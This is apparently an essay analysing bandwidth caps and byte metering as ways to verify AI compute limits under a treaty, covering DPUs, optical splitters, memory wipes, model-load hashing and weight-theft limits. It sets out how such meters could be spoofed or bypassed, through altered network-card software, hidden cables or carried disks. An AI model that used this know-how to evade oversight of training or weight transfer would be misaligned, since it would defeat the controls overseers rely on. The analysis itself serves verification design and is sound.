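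As one remedy, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose judging traffic by its total over a long period. A limit of 1 MB per second allows 2.6 TB over thirty days, so loading the 140 GB model would use about 5 percent of the month's allowance, while loading the 6 TB model would take more than twice the whole allowance. A long window also lets a violator accumulate unused allowance and use it later. The allowance for one 140 GB load would cover eight uncompressed updates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

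Lifting only the inbound limit, as Scher and Thiergart's switch could, avoids that problem. The meter needs only the traffic's direction and the time. But its readings can't show whether the 6 TB that arrived was the approved model or a version the prover had trained further the day before, since the two files are the same length. This limitation matters most for reinforcement learning.

The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest would close this gap by inspecting each model as it arrives. A less intrusive check would compare the file's hash with a list of approved hashes, so the verifier would never handle the parameters. The operator would have to send an identical file every time, because encrypting it with a new key would change the hash. A matching hash also proves only that the prover registered that file. If the treaty restricts what kind of model a site may serve, someone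 must examine the model at registration.

Clymer would use such a list together with memory wipes. The verifier makes the pod fill its memory with random data, checks samples to confirm that nothing else is stored there, and then lets an approved model reload at full speed, outside the cap. The wipe erases any training the pod had done. Clymer wants a wipe every few minutes, but Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Wiping one of its compute trays (the shelves that hold the chips) without the disks would take about 43 minutes. Frequent wipes would make it necessary to exempt loading from the cap, because a capped reload would take 13 hours and even a pod wiped only once a day would spend more than half its time waiting for its model.

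### Whose meter

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software monitor "trivially spoofable" because an average developer could make it report false numbers. They present it as a confidence-building measure for use within one country, where a company might adopt it voluntarily after a few weeks of engineering work.

In this protocol, the prover attests that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. The weakest form of attestation is the prover's word. A stronger form uses a TPM, a small security chip that can sign a record of the software a machine has started. That would show that the approved monitor was running. But the monitor gets its numbers from the network card, and a prover who had modified the card's software could feed false numbers to an unaltered monitor. The signature also provides no information about links that the monitor was not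 configured to watch.

The meter can run on a data processing unit (DPU) instead of the server's main processor. A DPU is a network card with its own processors and memory, so it can count or slow traffic without help from the server's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at the level of a single tray. They regard its success as further support for interconnect limits but give no measurements from it.

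Amodo Design's published measurements are for hashing all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link, which is harder than counting bytes. On Nvidia's BlueField-3 card, hashing leveled off at about 162 gigabits per second because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. Amodo Design concluded that the card was not viable for this. A byte meter needs only the length of each packet, so the result doesn't count against using DPUs to enforce a cap. The same card could also check model loads, since at 162 gigabits per second it would hash a 6 TB model in about five minutes.

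Control of a DPU is a problem because it sits inside the prover's server and runs software that one party installs on a chip that a third company designed. Rival states would have to agree on the DPU's location, its software and its chip.

Lucid Computing suggests avoiding the argument by passing all traffic through two devices in series, one made by each party. If the prover's device lets too much through, the verifier's stops it, so the verifier need not trust the prover's hardware. Neither device has to report anything to enforce a cap, which removes the most obvious route for leaking secrets. If the devices do report totals, the two sides can compare them, and a persistent difference shows that one is wrong. The weakness is reliability, because a failure in either device disconnects the pod, and a hostile verifier could cause one deliberately.

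A passive optical splitter carries less of this risk because it contains no electronics. Each party can count the same signal with its own equipment, and neither can alter the traffic. As in Cankaya's tap design, a second splitter lets the prover check what the verifier receives. This works especially well for byte totals because, if both sides count by the same rule, there is only one correct number, so the total can't carry a hidden message. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* bases a whole verification system on this principle, and the only parts both sides must trust are simple analog components that they can inspect.

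Splitters can measure traffic but can't restrict it, so a violation would only set off an alarm. They also weaken the signal. Cankaya expects that diverting a tenth of the light would measurably increase failures across a large site, because some links have little light to spare, and recommends diverting only a twentieth where possible.

Two states could therefore obtain a byte count they both trust, using parts that are mostly already on sale. To that extent, the claim that byte counts are easy to attest is right, but it does not apply to the software version Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

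### The undeclared cable

Even a perfect meter measures only the traffic on its own cable. A single hidden 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, 400 times Lucid's cap, and could move a 6 TB model in two minutes while every official meter showed ordinary customer traffic.

The hidden route could be an employee carrying disks. One 8 TB disk carried from one pod to another each day would average 93 MB per second, three quarters of Lucid's cap. The delay would be severe, and whether pods could usefully train together with one exchange a day depends on the training method. But a verifier who relied on the meters would not detect the transfers.

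Comparing meters helps a little. The number of bytes the router sends to the pods should match the number the pods receive, and a mismatch would reveal traffic that left the declared path. The comparison would not detect a direct cable between two pods, because its traffic never passes through the router or the meters.

Cankaya therefore makes "no bypass" a separate requirement, meaning all traffic into and out of the computing equipment must pass at least one tap. Cankaya advises keeping different kinds of traffic on physically separate networks, because an inspector can confirm where a wire runs more reliably than what the addresses in its packets mean. Placing several taps along a path helps expose unexpected routes. In Cankaya's overview of a complete system, air-gapping (cutting a site off from outside networks) and physical monitoring supplement the taps.

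Inspectors would need a plan of every cable and port, including those on the administrators' networks, which the four-GPU prototype did not monitor. They would have to compare the plan with the building, seal unused ports, and open a sample of servers to look for radios and extra network cards. They would then need cameras and unannounced visits to confirm that nothing changed after they left. They would have to check disks as carefully as cables. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway much more elaborate than a byte meter, but they still place undeclared computing resources entirely outside their scope.

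Bytes are therefore hard to hide only inside a boundary that people have inspected. Much of the cost and intrusion of a byte-based system would come from that inspection. A hashed tap would need it too, so this is no reason to prefer a tap to a meter. But it does count against describing byte limits as quick and cheap, since the inspection takes longer than the counting.

### What totals disclose to a rival

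Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe byte reports as privacy-preserving. The totals contain neither users' words nor model parameters, and the operator can encrypt everything that passes through the limiter. They concede that the reports could reveal something about the models but think operators could easily deal with that.

A commercial rival would still learn a good deal about a company's sales from byte counts. At 250 bytes per token, 96 MB per second is about 385,000 tokens per second. At $2 per million tokens, the price in Cankaya's example, that pod earns about $67,000 a day. Daily totals for every pod would show how fast the company was growing and whether a new product had sold.

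Loading a model reveals its approximate size. A 6 TB transfer means 6 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 3 trillion at two, and a rival who knew the company's usual number format could tell which. Lucid had to estimate the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which a log of model loads might have revealed. The dates of the loads would also show how often the company replaced its models. Readings taken many times a second would reveal more, so hourly totals are better.

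The verifier rarely needs the totals. To enforce a cap, it only needs to know whether a pod exceeded the limit, and the equipment could withhold the total unless that happened. An operator could also pad its traffic so that every pod always transmitted at exactly the permitted rate. This would completely hide the volume of business without weakening the cap, because the cap's protection depends only on the maximum rate. However, padding would ruin a system that looks for suspicious changes below the limit, so the parties would have to choose between the privacy it provides and those alerts.

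### Limits on outbound traffic as a precedent

AI companies already have their own reason to limit bandwidth, which is to stop thieves from copying their models. The parameters of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a low limit on outbound traffic slows theft and gives the company time to notice it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite Anthropic's use of such limits in ASL-3, the security measures the company documented in 2025 for its more capable models.

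This is useful evidence that a company can run a large AI service with restricted outbound traffic. It is much weaker evidence about attestation, because Anthropic controls its own meters and wants them to be accurate. Anthropic is also defending against thieves, while a treaty may have to guard against the operator itself.

The amount of data involved also differs. A thief has to take one particular model, so its size sets a rough minimum for how much they must send. Even compressed to one bit per parameter, Lucid's 6-trillion-parameter model would be 750 GB, which would take almost nine days to send at 1 MB per second. The company can calculate this minimum in advance and choose a limit to match. It also has to watch the running total, since a patient thief could send the full 6 TB in about eight weeks while using only 1 percent of Lucid's cap.

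Training has no known minimum of this kind. A security team can base its limit on the size of a file it already has, but a treaty verifier has to base its limit on the best training method anyone might be using.
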